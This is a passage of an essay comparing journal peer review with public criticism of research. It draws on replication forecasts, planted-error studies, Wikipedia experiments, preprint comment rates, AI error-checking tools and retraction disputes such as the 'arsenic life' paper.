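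This is weak evidence for public criticism, even though the forecasters were a crowd and organisers recruited many of them through blogs and Twitter. SCORE's market team also advertised on the discussion forum LessWrong, in *Help forecast study replication in this social science*, offering more than $100,000 in prizes. But the forecasters' task differed from commenting on a forum. They gave a probability for each claim they were given, interesting or not, and the organisers paid them for being right. A commenter picks a paper that looks worth arguing about, can read everyone else's opinion first, and gets attention or votes for a persuasive post.

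The simple average of private survey estimates correlated with the outcomes almost as strongly as market prices did (0.56 versus 0.58). Much of the benefit seems to come from pooling many judgements, which a journal could do by polling a few dozen readers.

Discussion may do little to improve a crowd's predictions. In the COVID-19 study, people in small groups privately estimated whether each claim would replicate, discussed it, and then estimated again. The accuracy of the experienced groups fell from 69% to 64%, while that of the beginners rose from 59% to 66%. Neither beat the 66% that anyone would have scored by predicting that every claim would replicate. A separate market on the same claims reached 69%, and its starting prices, which the organisers had calculated from p-values alone, did best at 76%. With 29 claims, these gaps amount to two or three answers, so the ranking means little.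 Still, the crowd's judgement helped little with unreviewed papers on an urgent topic, where a fast judgement would be most valuable.

Other forecasts of replication were also inaccurate. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes an earlier survey about five cancer experiments on mice, none of which replicated. Experts predicted significance correctly in only 30% of cases. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found that traders expected 70% of a set of classic psychology findings to replicate, but 57% did.

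SCORE's own forecasts were about as accurate as the earlier ones. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports 73% accuracy for the markets and 68% for structured groups, checked against 37 replications. The hope expressed in the LessWrong advertisement was to beat 80%.

A forecast is also a poor substitute for a correction. A price of 0.25 signals to readers that something may be wrong but doesn't identify the problem, so an author who disagrees has no specific criticism to answer. Forecasts are probably most useful for deciding which claims somebody should check, which is the use Holzmeister and colleagues tested.

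### Who exposed the crisis

Warnings appeared in journals long before anyone spoke of a replication crisis. In 1975 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald wrote about prejudice against negative results, and in 1979 Robert Rosenthal described the "file drawer problem", in which unsuccessful studies never leave the researcher's office. Both articles were published in *Psychological Bulletin*, a leading journal, so formal review did not suppress the general objection. Psychologists read and cited it but changed their practices little.

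Two papers in 2011 made the replication problem harder to ignore. In one, Daryl Bem, a respected social psychologist, reported nine experiments in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, most of which seemed to show that people could sense future events. When another team failed to repeat one of his effects, the journal rejected their paper without review because it did not publish replications.

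The same year, Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn published *False-Positive Psychology*. They showed that a few common practices, such as adding participants until a result becomes significant, could raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 60%. They used such practices on real data to get a statistically significant result that listening to a Beatles song made people younger.

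That paper went through peer review, and in 2013 its authors started a blog, Data Colada, where they reanalyse published studies and explain what they find. Their best-known cases show how much the two models can depend on each other. In 2012, PNAS published a study claiming that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020, its authors reported in the same journal that the effect did not replicate, and they posted the original data. Anonymous researchers noticed that the numbers in one experiment looked invented, Data Colada published the evidence in August 2021, and PNAS retracted the paper the following month. The formal replication had cast doubt on the claim, but outsiders examining the posted data discovered that part of it was fake.

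The statistician Andrew Gelman played a different part. His blog gave researchers a place to argue about particular papers and methods, week after week, when journals had little room for either. Gelman and Eric Loken also circulated an influential explanation online in 2013, which they called the garden of forking paths. A researcher who runs only one analysis can still get a false positive if they would have chosen a different analysis had the data looked different. This meant that honest people could produce unreliable results without noticing, which was a more useful message than an accusation. (Not everyone welcomed the bloggers, and some psychologists objected strongly to their tone.)

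The blogs could not measure how common bad papers were. A critic who shows that ten papers are bad may have picked them for that reason. To estimate how common such papers are, hundreds of people had to repeat studies they had not chosen for their flaws. The Open Science Collaboration did this partly in public, posting its plans and data online, and then published the result in *Science*.

According to The Psychologist, Brian Nosek, who led the project, told reporters that it showed science correcting itself. He also said that the volunteers would receive little individual credit for their time. Both statements are true, but the second makes the first less reassuring. Neither journals nor blogs had a regular way of getting this work done.

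### Reviewing the plan before the results

The most promising reform to come out of the crisis is the registered report, which moves peer review to an earlier stage. Authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data, and referees criticise the plan. If the editor accepts it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the authors carry it out properly.

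Registered reports remove two of the causes of false positives. The journal can't favor positive results, because it decides whether to publish before the results exist. The authors have little to gain from trying several analyses, because the referees have already seen which one they promised to run.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which might be expected to fail more often, but even in the registered reports of original studies, only about half of the results were positive.

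A lower rate of positive results doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate of errors, since researchers may, for example, choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. But a 96% rate of positive results was never believable. To reach it honestly, psychologists would have to be right about almost everything they test and run studies large enough to detect nearly every effect. The most likely explanation for most of the gap is that registered reports allow negative results to be published.

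Early review also lets referees correct problems while they are still easy to fix. Redfield complained that the arsenic team did not seem to have washed the DNA before measuring it, but by then the paper was out and the team had a famous result to defend. A referee who had read the plan could have asked for an extra washing step.

Replication projects such as SCORE also had their plans reviewed before the work began, so some of the best evidence against ordinary peer review comes from studies that were reviewed at this earlier stage.

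Registered reports don't suit all research. A theorist has no data to collect, and a researcher exploring an unfamiliar dataset may not have a question yet. Authors also have to wait for referees before they can start, and in a fast-moving field their subject may be out of date by the time the reviews arrive. Researchers willing to invent data can still invent it to fit an approved plan.

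## How many errors each model finds

Planted-error studies can measure how many mistakes referees catch because the researchers know in advance what the mistakes are. A failed replication doesn't show how many mistakes a referee should have noticed in the manuscript. Mastroianni's low detection rates come from planted-error studies at medical journals.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

In the 1990s Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight errors to a paper that the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 potential referees. Richard Smith, the journal's editor at the time, reported in *Peer review: reform or revolution?* (1997) that 221 replied. The median referee spotted two errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none.

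Godlee's team also tried hiding the authors' names from some referees and asking some to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group didn't know they were in a study. They did no better, so the low scores probably don't come from referees putting less effort into a test.

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues went further and made up a whole paper. The fake paper described a trial of a migraine drug and contained ten major errors and 13 minor ones. The 203 referees who reviewed it for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* found about a third of the major errors on average. About 68% of them did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. This is more worrying than the average, because checking conclusions against results is one of a referee's most basic tasks.

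The largest of these studies is Schroter, Black and colleagues' *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). They recruited 607 *BMJ* referees and sent each the same three papers over the course of the study. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the referees found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, adds that between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper and that they typically found only about one of the five minor errors.

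Referees reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a clinical trial, chance should decide which patients get the treatment, because otherwise the healthier ones may end up in one group. Over 60% of referees who recommended rejecting a paper pointed out this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Referees were especially poor at noticing errors about a study's context.

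These averages may understate how many errors the referees could have found. Houghton points out that some recommended rejection before they had identified every error, and some may have known little about clinical trials. Stopping early is reasonable when the goal is to filter papers, since one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper, but it leaves the author unaware of the other errors.

Schroter's team also tested training by giving some referees a workshop, others a self-taught package, and a control group neither. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints and open review, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the control group soon afterwards, but the benefit was gone six months later. Cochrane, which compiles evidence on medical questions, reviewed ten studies of training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

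Adding a different kind of referee looks more promising. In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) pooled randomised trials and found that training did not improve referees' reports. Adding a statistician to the referees did improve the final manuscript, by 0.58 standard deviations, a moderate effect. That result comes from two trials at one Spanish journal, covering about a hundred manuscripts in total, and the scale measured how clearly a paper reported its research, not whether the research was right. Still, a statistician would plausibly notice things that another doctor would not.

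### Errors planted in Wikipedia

This evidence shows that referees miss most errors, but not that the public would find more. Smith complained in 1997 that nobody had compared peer review with letting editors publish what they liked and having readers sort the good from the bad in the letters pages. Nobody seems to have planted errors in preprints or forum posts to see whether readers catch them, either. The closest thing to a test of public criticism comes from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit.

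Alexander Halavais, a professor, inserted small falsehoods into Wikipedia, including claims that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass lived in Syracuse for four years and that *The Rescuers Down Under* won an Oscar for film editing. He expected such obscure errors to last for some time, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006).

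The philosopher P. D. Magnus got a less favourable result in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), after adding invented facts to articles about philosophers. According to Anderson's *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, with a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes. Magnus's raw data, published in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, list 36 false statements, of which editors removed 15, marked three as doubtful and left 18 alone.

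Some of the false claims survived for no obvious reason. An editor removed the claim that Hegel got drunk and ran naked through a foyer chanting the Lord's Prayer in Latin, but nobody removed the claim that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart owned the sword that cut off Tycho Brahe's nose. A false statement about David Hume wrestling with sportsmen in Bristol lasted about 52 hours, until a vandal filled the same article with obscenities. The editor who cleaned up the vandalism noticed the wrestling claim two minutes later and asked for a source.

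Wikipedia lists every user's changes, so an editor who finds one bad edit can check what else that person has done, a technique referees lack. Magnus tried to prevent this, but by Anderson's account editors still caught 20% to 25% of the lies this way. Twice, a single editor removed three in a row. The same technique may explain Halavais's results. It would work well against a scientist who repeatedly fakes data, but much less well against honest mistakes, because one algebra mistake is weak evidence of errors in an author's other papers.

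Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and got "surprisingly similar results". Wikipedia apparently still corrects errors at about the same rate, though it has changed a great deal since the first experiment.

### Why the two tests are not equivalent

The 29% of major errors that a *BMJ* referee found in Schroter's first paper can't be compared directly with the 42% of lies that Wikipedia's editors removed, because the first figure is for one person working alone and the second is for everyone who happened to look at the articles. Two or three referees together would find more than one does.

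The tasks were also very different. Wikipedia shows editors which words someone has just added, so a volunteer looking for vandalism can go straight to the suspicious sentence. A referee gets a whole manuscript with nothing marked, and some of its flaws may be things the authors left out.

A Wikipedia editor could also remove a statement without knowing it was false. One editor removed a lie about Michel Foucault's paintings and sent Magnus's account an automatic warning about adding unsourced material. Another removed a lie about Heidegger because it gave "undue weight to trivial assertion". Either editor might have removed a true sentence for the same reason, whereas someone who criticises a paper has to explain what is wrong with it.

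Other differences favour the referees. They had agreed to check a paper, while volunteers had to come across Magnus's lies, and he judged the results after two days. The Wikipedia studies are good evidence that volunteers can correct simple falsehoods very quickly but overlook about half of them. The studies provide almost no evidence about how well the public can find a flaw in a statistical analysis.

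### What extra readers can find

Without a direct comparison, arithmetic can at least show when more readers would help. Suppose each reader has a 29% chance of spotting each error, about the rate Schroter's team measured, and the readers work independently. The chance that three readers all miss an error is 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.36, so together they would find about 64% of the errors. Thirty readers would miss about one error in 29,000.

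This argument for a crowd assumes that all errors are equally hard to find, and Schroter's results show that they aren't. Suppose instead that each reader has a 58% chance of spotting each error in one half and no chance of spotting any in the other. A single reader still finds 29% of the errors on average, three readers together find 46%, and no crowd can find more than 50%.

A third possibility, between these two, is that one in three errors is fairly obvious, with a 67% chance of detection, and the rest are hard, with a 10% chance. One reader again finds 29% of the errors on average.

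| Number of independent readers | All errors equally hard | Half of the errors invisible | A third easy, the rest hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 42% |
| 3 | 64% | 46% | 50% |
| 5 | 82% | 49% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 77% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 97% |

All three columns fit the average score of a single referee, but they differ in how much a large audience helps. It helps a lot if the errors that referees miss are merely hard to spot, because somebody will eventually notice them, but if those errors are invisible, the thirtieth reader is no more useful than the fifth.

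Whether an error is invisible depends partly on what the authors publish, and it can also depend on who reads the paper. Readers, however many there were, could not have found the invented numbers in the 2012 honesty study until its authors posted the data. Thirty doctors may miss a statistical error that is obvious to the first statistician who reads the paper. So an editor with three referees could find more errors by demanding the data and choosing one referee from another field than by adding ten more referees like the first three.

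### The jury theorem

Finding an error is not quite the same as judging a paper, and the best-known mathematical argument for crowds is about judging. Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, argue that a system in which anyone can review a paper in public would sort good papers from bad more reliably than journals do. (Bright and Heesen had earlier treated this kind of sorting as a neutral factor in their case for abolishing review before publication. Here they count it in favour.)

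They start from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. A jury votes on whether a statement is true, and the majority wins. If the jurors vote independently and are right more than half the time on average, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. If each juror is right 51% of the time, a jury of 100 reaches the wrong verdict about 38% of the time, and a jury of 100,000 does so about once in ten billion trials.

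In peer review, the statement being judged is something like "this paper is of high quality". Arvan and his co-authors argue that anyone who defends journal review already accepts most of the theorem's conditions, because if papers didn't differ in quality, or reviewers couldn't recognise it better than chance, an editor might as well pick papers at random. Given those conditions, five reviewers should judge a paper more accurately than three.

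Their second version replaces the yes-or-no vote with numerical scores, which a reader averages. Each score has a variance of σ² around the paper's true quality, but the average of *n* independent scores has a variance of only σ²/*n*, so the average of twelve scores will typically be half as far from the true quality as the average of three. In their third version, reviewers care about different features of a paper, such as whether its claims are too sweeping or too timid. Each reviewer has biases, but if these are equally likely to point in any direction, they tend to cancel out as the number of reviewers grows.

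The mathematics is sound, so any disagreement has to be about the conditions.

An editor might choose more competent reviewers than the public would supply. Arvan and colleagues reply that there is no clear evidence of this, and that journal referees agree with each other too little to be very reliable. They cite an experiment in which researchers resubmitted articles to the psychology journals that had already published them. Nine went through review without anyone recognising them, and the journals rejected eight of these, in many cases for "serious methodological flaws". This shows that the journals were inconsistent, but after the replication crisis it is quite possible that the second set of referees was right.

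The argument for using many reviewers is also weaker when each one is often wrong. If reviewers are right only 51% of the time, going from three reviewers to five raises the chance that the majority is right from 51.5% to just 51.9%. If they are right 60% of the time, the chance rises from 65% to 68%. Large gains require much better reviewers, or far more of them than an ordinary paper will attract.

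For a paper with a subtle but fatal flaw, the theorem can even work in reverse. Most of Baxt's referees failed to notice that the conclusions didn't follow from the results. If only 29% of readers notice a flaw like that and everyone else approves of the paper, a majority of three readers will reach the right verdict about 20% of the time, and a larger crowd will do worse. Because the readers who know what is wrong are outvoted, public criticism is useful for catching errors when readers look at the best objection, not when they count how many people liked the paper. The scores and averages in this proposal are better suited to recommending papers than to correcting them, although the proposal would also make each review public.

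*Independence.* Referees usually write their reports without seeing each other's, but public commenters can read each other's comments. Arvan and his co-authors accept that a large group whose opinions are correlated may do worse than a small group of independent reviewers. Under their second version of the theorem, if every pair of reviewers' scores has a correlation of 0.4, the variance of the average can never fall below 0.4σ², however many people join in. The average of three independent referees' scores has a variance of 0.33σ², so they would do better than a correlated crowd of any size.

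They give several reasons to expect a lower correlation. Academics like to disagree, and a reader can be influenced by an earlier review and still add some insight. They also point to the replication markets, where traders could see the price and still did at least as well as people surveyed privately. But those markets rewarded accuracy, which comment sections usually don't, and herding is a known problem in online discussion.

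Arvan and his co-authors have a good argument that public reviewing could produce more usable reviews per paper without extra work, because public reports would accumulate instead of disappearing whenever a journal rejects a paper. Revisions would make some of the old reviews obsolete, but probably not all of them.

Their case depends on people continuing to review, though. They think a social norm would develop, as it has for journals, but describe the evidence from mathematics and physics as anecdotal at best. They also acknowledge that their arguments would favour the journals if public review led to fewer reviews per paper, which someone could check by counting.

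### How many papers get any criticism

Coverage is the share of works that receive any substantive check. Formal review has an advantage here because any paper that an editor sends to referees, even a dull one, normally gets at least one report.

*Analysis of single comments left for bioRxiv preprints till September 2019* (Malički, Costello and colleagues, 2021) found that only 3,265 of the 56,427 preprints on bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology, had a comment on the site, or 6%. The data leave out comments from before May 2015, so the true share was probably a little higher, but still under 10%. The share changed little when the pandemic drew far more attention to preprints. *Characterization of Comments About bioRxiv and medRxiv Preprints* (Carneiro and colleagues, 2023) found that 7.3% of 52,736 preprints from 2020, including medical ones, had received a comment.

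Most comments also have little substance. Malički's team read the comments on 1,983 preprints that had received exactly one comment each. Almost a third came from the preprint's own authors, usually to announce that a journal had published it. The comments from other people had a median length of 38 words. Of these, 42% contained praise, 17% contained criticism, and 6% contained only praise, such as "Amazing work!". Only 12%, or 168 comments, resembled a full referee's report.

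Half of those full reviews took more than 46 days to appear. That is faster than most journals, but much slower than the two days Redfield needed for the arsenic paper.

bioRxiv had about one comment for every nine preprints, while a journal collects one to three reports for each paper it sends out for review. On these figures, public criticism does not meet the condition that Arvan and his co-authors set. Their proposal might still work if universities and journals persuaded people to review in public instead of in private, since opening a comment section evidently doesn't attract many reviewers by itself.

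Counts of comments on preprint sites miss a good deal of public criticism. Redfield wrote on her own blog, and Mastroianni's readers emailed him. Scientists also discuss papers on social media and on PubPeer, a site for commenting on published research. Malički's team notes that commenting is rare on PubPeer too, and that the US National Library of Medicine closed its commenting service, PubMed Commons, because so few people used it. The true coverage of public criticism must be higher than 7%, but nobody knows by how much.

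A lack of comments on a preprint is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that several experts read it and found nothing wrong, or that nobody read it. An editor who receives a referee's report at least knows that somebody looked at the paper.

The table above gives a rough idea of how many papers public critics would have to cover to find as many errors as referees. Suppose that every journal paper gets three referees, and that a paper attracts either thirty public critics or none. If a third of errors are easy to find and the rest are hard, the critics would have to cover about 52% of papers. If all errors are equally hard, the figure is 64%, and if half are invisible, it is 93%. Actual coverage is probably well below these figures, even with a generous allowance for criticism on blogs and social media, and few papers that get comments get thirty.

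Counting papers equally is a little unfair to public criticism, however, because its readers choose what to look at. In 2007 Garrett Lisi, a physicist with no academic post, posted "An Exceptionally Simple Theory of Everything" on arXiv. Physicists criticized it in detail on blogs and in further preprints, and most concluded that it was flawed. In 2012 the mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki posted about 500 pages meant to prove the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Mathematicians worked through them and debated potential flaws in public. Arvan and his co-authors use both examples to show that open discussion can work for an unknown author and for a very long proof. The examples do show that, but both papers made sensational claims. A flawed paper that matters mostly because other researchers quietly build on its method may never attract that kind of audience.

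### Software that looks for errors

A language model can read every paper, including those nobody wants to read, so AI checkers could largely solve the coverage problem. Journals could run them on submissions, and anyone could run them on preprints. How useful they are depends on how many real errors they find and how many false alarms people must sort through.

In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT 5 to find at least one error in the article featured on Wikipedia's front page each day for a month from 5 October 2025. Wikipedia's editors had already reviewed these articles for accuracy and given them their highest rating, which only 0.1% of articles hold. In 28 of the 31 articles, the model found something that Bayer, an editor with more than 20 years' experience, agreed was an error. Bayer considered a few of these errors nitpicky but most of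 them serious.

Some errors were easy to spot. One article converted five miles into ten kilometres. Another listed a skyscraper as having 70 floors in its summary box and 67 in the text. An anonymous user had apparently vandalised one of these figures in 2020, and the change stayed for over five years. Wikipedia's editors remove many falsehoods within hours, but those that survive the first few days can last a long time, even in articles that many people read.

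The model also raised false alarms. It flagged 28 possible errors in the 15 articles featured from 6 to 20 October. Bayer accepted 18 of these, rejected six, and considered the other four inconclusive or beside the point. In one case the model reported that a title lacked a hyphen when the hyphen was there. The instruction to find "at least one error" may have encouraged false alarms, because it implied that there was an error to find. Bayer often had to spend considerable time learning about a topic to judge whether a reported error was real.

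Research papers are harder to check than encyclopedia articles, and the results for them vary widely. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of these errors, and only about 6% of its complaints matched a known error. Some of its other complaints may have been about real mistakes that nobody had reported, so the share of false alarms is probably a little below 94%. But o3 did no better at finding serious errors than the referees did at finding planted ones.

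Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, got much better results with a checker based on GPT-5. They looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Human experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper from NeurIPS 2025, even though these papers had all passed formal review. Most of the mistakes were minor, though, and a paper with a wrong sign in an appendix can still reach the right conclusion.

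These two studies differ partly because one used newer models and partly because they defined errors differently. Son's team tested whether a model would find the particular mistake that undermined a paper, while Bianchi's team tested whether the mistakes a model reported were real. A model can do well on the second test and still miss a paper's most important flaw. Models have improved quickly since 2025, so both sets of results probably understate how well a current model could check a formula or a table.

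Models seem to be improving much less, if at all, at judging whether research is worth doing. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

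These scores are imprecise. Random guessing on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model in August was barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't mean that a model judges worse than chance. The human score also shows that experts often disagree about which proposal is better. But an AI checker that could take over a referee's judgement, and not just the search for mistakes, should score above 50%.

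## How long it takes to change the record, and whether readers notice

A critic who finds an error in a published paper can write to the journal, if the journal accepts criticism. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, checked 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 fields. They found that 207 (63%) accepted post-publication critique, as letters, longer commentaries or comments on the journal's website. All 15 journals in clinical medicine did, compared with seven in computer science and two in mathematics.

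### Writing to the journal

Journals that accept criticism often restrict its length and timing. Among journals with a word limit, the median limit was 1,000 words, and among those with a deadline, the median was 12 weeks after publication. *The New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of 175 words within three weeks, and *The Lancet* allowed 250 words within two weeks. *Science* allowed 1,000 words for a technical comment, so Redfield would have had to shorten her blog post on the arsenic paper heavily to submit it.

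Word limits keep a letters page readable, but deadlines are harder to defend because repeating an experiment before criticising it usually takes more than 12 weeks. Some journals are more flexible. *Neurology* exempts letters about possible errors in the data from its eight-week deadline, and *The New England Journal of Medicine* also accepts short web comments with no stated deadline.

Hardwicke's team then picked 2,066 research articles from 2018 at random from the journals that accepted critique. In 2021, only 39 of the articles (1.9%) had a link to any criticism on their web pages. The team also counted the critiques the journals had published that year and found a higher rate, about six for every 100 research articles. Part of the gap may be due to journals that publish a critique without linking to it from the paper, so a reader who opens the paper won't see that it was criticized.

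The 58 critiques of the 39 articles had little visible effect. Authors replied to 44 critiques, and in 41 of those replies they said that their main claims still stood. Only two of the 58 led to a correction.

Hardwicke's team did not judge who was right, so this doesn't prove that authors are stubborn. Most critiques were short (the median was 251 words) and questioned how the authors had interpreted their results, which people can honestly disagree about. Only seven of the 58 contained new data or a new analysis. Critics often had little to work with, because in 43 cases the original paper had no statement about whether its data were available. The sample also left out retracted papers, so a critique that led to a retraction would not have been counted.

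Critiques appeared reasonably quickly. Half of the letters were published within 133 days of the article, and half of the web comments within 63 days. The bigger problem is that people seldom write them, and this seems to be worse in psychology. According to *How Do Psychology Journals Handle Postpublication Critique*, a 2025 study, 23% of 100 randomly chosen psychology journals and 38% of 100 prominent ones explicitly invited critiques in 2023. Of the 101 articles inspected from each group, none from the random journals and one from the prominent journals had a critique. Samples that small can't rule out a true rate of 3% or 4%, but even that would be low for a field that had spent a decade discussing its own unreliability.

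### From PubPeer to the journal

Critics can bypass journals by posting on PubPeer, which opened in 2012 and allows anonymous comments. These comments don't change the paper, so an editor still has to issue a notice, which may be an erratum (a correction), an expression of concern or a retraction.

Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, measured how often journals issue notices for papers criticized on PubPeer. They sorted 17,244 papers by the keywords in their PubPeer comments and judged that 14,290 deserved a notice, because commenters had reported honest errors, faulty methods, manipulated data or images, or publishing fraud such as plagiarism. Journals had issued notices for 21.5% of those papers. Errata typically came 296 days after the PubPeer comment, and retractions 541 days after.

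The 21.5% figure probably makes journals look worse than they are. Some of the newer cases were still open, and Ortega and Delgado-Quirós estimate that the figure for papers published in 2019 will eventually reach 34%. More importantly, they relied on commenters' allegations, and PubPeer doesn't check whether those are true. A journal that correctly decides not to act on an unfounded complaint is therefore counted as having failed to issue a notice.

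If half of the complaints were unfounded and journals rightly ignored all of those, journals would have acted on 43% of the papers that deserved it. For that figure to reach 80%, about 73% of the complaints would have to be unfounded. Nobody knows the real share, but it would have to be very high for the journals' record to look good.

The response rate also depends on which complaints are thought to deserve a response. Wager and Veitch, in *The Role of PubPeer Comments in Alerting Editors to Serious Problems*, read all the PubPeer comments on research articles in three medical journals up to the end of 2016. They judged that only 12 of 177 comments, on nine articles, raised a possible fraud or error that might require the journal to act. The journals had issued five notices. If all five concerned these nine articles, the journals had dealt with more than half of the serious cases. Ortega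 and Delgado-Quirós think that complaints about methods should count too, which raises the number of articles to 31 and lowers the response rate to 16%.

PubPeer looks much more effective if one starts from the retractions. In *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (2026), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations each that journals had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. She had expected 10% to 20% of them to have PubPeer comments from before the retraction or withdrawal, but found that 58% did.

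Both results can be true because they are shares of different things. Imagine that commenters flag 1,000 papers and journals retract 215 of them. Journals also retract 155 papers that nobody flagged. Then 215 of the 370 retracted papers, or 58%, had an earlier comment, although journals left 785 of the flagged papers alone. (The real figures come from different sets of papers, and the 21.5% includes errata, so this only shows that they don't conflict.)

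A comment that precedes a retraction didn't necessarily cause it. The editors whom Wager and Veitch contacted had not seen the PubPeer comments about their articles and had acted on information from elsewhere. Papers with more than 100 citations have more readers who might complain, so the share for ordinary retracted papers could be lower. Still, 58% is high enough that commenters probably prompted many of these retractions.

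Bishop argues that retractions are also evidence that the commenters were right, since publishers dislike retracting papers and fear being sued. That is reasonable for the complaints that led to a retraction, but it doesn't apply to the rest.

Ten prolific commenters wrote the first PubPeer comment on 27% of the retracted papers, and their true share may be higher because some people change pseudonyms with every post. PubPeer is mainly a place for a few skilled volunteers to publish their findings. Bishop says an employee at a publisher could check the new posts in about 40 minutes a day.

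### Five disputed papers

Averages hide where the time goes. The table follows five papers in four well-known disputes.

| Paper | Published | Early public criticism | What largely settled the matter | Change to the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Arsenic life", *Science* | 2 December 2010 | 3–4 December 2010 | Two failed replications, July 2012 | Retracted 24 July 2025 |
| Ranga Dias's first room-temperature superconductor, *Nature* | 14 October 2020 | October 2020 | Analysis of raw data released in November 2021 | Retracted September 2022 |
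| Dias's second, *Nature* | 8 March 2023 | 8 March 2023 | The journal's investigation and a request from eight co-authors | Retracted 7 November 2023 |
| LK-99, preprint | 22 July 2023 | Late July 2023 | Tests of impurities and purer samples, August 2023 | None |
| Surgisphere, *The Lancet* | 22 May 2020 | 28 May 2020 | The company withheld its data from auditors | Retracted 4 June 2020 |

In every case, someone objected publicly within about a week, but the change to the record took from 13 days to more than 14 years.

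### The arsenic paper

Other scientists besides Redfield criticized the paper in early December 2010, and *Arsenic bacteria* (Yong, 2010) recorded their objections by date. On 3 December the biochemist John Sutherland objected that DNA containing arsenic would not be stable in water. The next day, when Redfield posted her analysis, the geochemist Alex Bradley made a similar argument from the authors' procedure. They had put the DNA in water, which should have broken it up if arsenic held it together. By 7 December the science writer Carl Zimmer had called a dozen scientists, and nearly all of them thought the authors had not made their case.

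(The critics did not all admire each other. Hazel Barton, another microbiologist, thought Redfield's review was as flawed as the paper and recommended Bradley's instead.)

*Science* delayed the print version until June 2011 so the objections could appear with it. Redfield's replication, posted as *Absence of arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (2012), found no arsenic built into the bacterium's DNA. *Science* published it that July along with another failed replication. That settled the question for most biologists about 19 months after the dispute began, but changing the record took another 13 years.

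The formal process still took months after the editors decided to act, and it left the authors with a legitimate grievance. Anbar told Retraction Watch that the authors and the journal began negotiating the text of the notice in January 2025, with COPE mediating. By his account, the journal first relied on the failed replications. After the authors explained how these differed from their experiment, they heard nothing for months, then received a draft that cited "expanded standards" without naming an error. The editors did name contamination in a blog post, which the authors first saw when a reporter sent it to them. Thorp said that a retraction notice doesn't usually include such detail.

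Anbar is right that a notice should tell readers what is wrong with the paper. His complaint about procedure doesn't make the arsenic claim any more likely to be true.

Some people who agree that the paper was wrong still think *Science* should not have retracted it. Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, argues in *Science finally retracts the 2010 “arsenic life” paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon* (Why Evolution Is True, 2025) that many honest papers draw conclusions their data don't support, and that the data may still be useful. He would have attached a note about the failed replications and reserved retraction for fraud and misconduct. The chemist Steven Benner, who had voiced doubts at NASA's 2010 press conference, told Scientific American (*‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*) that the paper should stay as "an object lesson on how wonky results get fixed".

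Redfield, by contrast, commented under Coyne's post that retraction would stop the error from misleading newcomers. Patricia Foster, a biologist and research ethicist, made the same point to Scientific American, noting that new papers were still citing the study. She wanted the retraction notice to state clearly that nobody suspected misconduct.

Anyone can still read the retracted paper under a warning label, and Coyne wants a warning too, so the two camps disagree mainly over the word "retracted." Many scientists hear it as an accusation, and as long as they do, authors will fight retractions and editors will hesitate to use them for honest mistakes. *Science* has nevertheless retracted ten papers for unintended errors since 2019. The argument was still going in June 2026, when the Swiss magazine Horizons covered it in *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026).

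### Two superconductors from one laboratory

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but known ones need extreme cold or very high pressure. In October 2020 Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, reported in *Nature* that a compound of hydrogen, carbon and sulfur could superconduct at about 15°C under high pressure.

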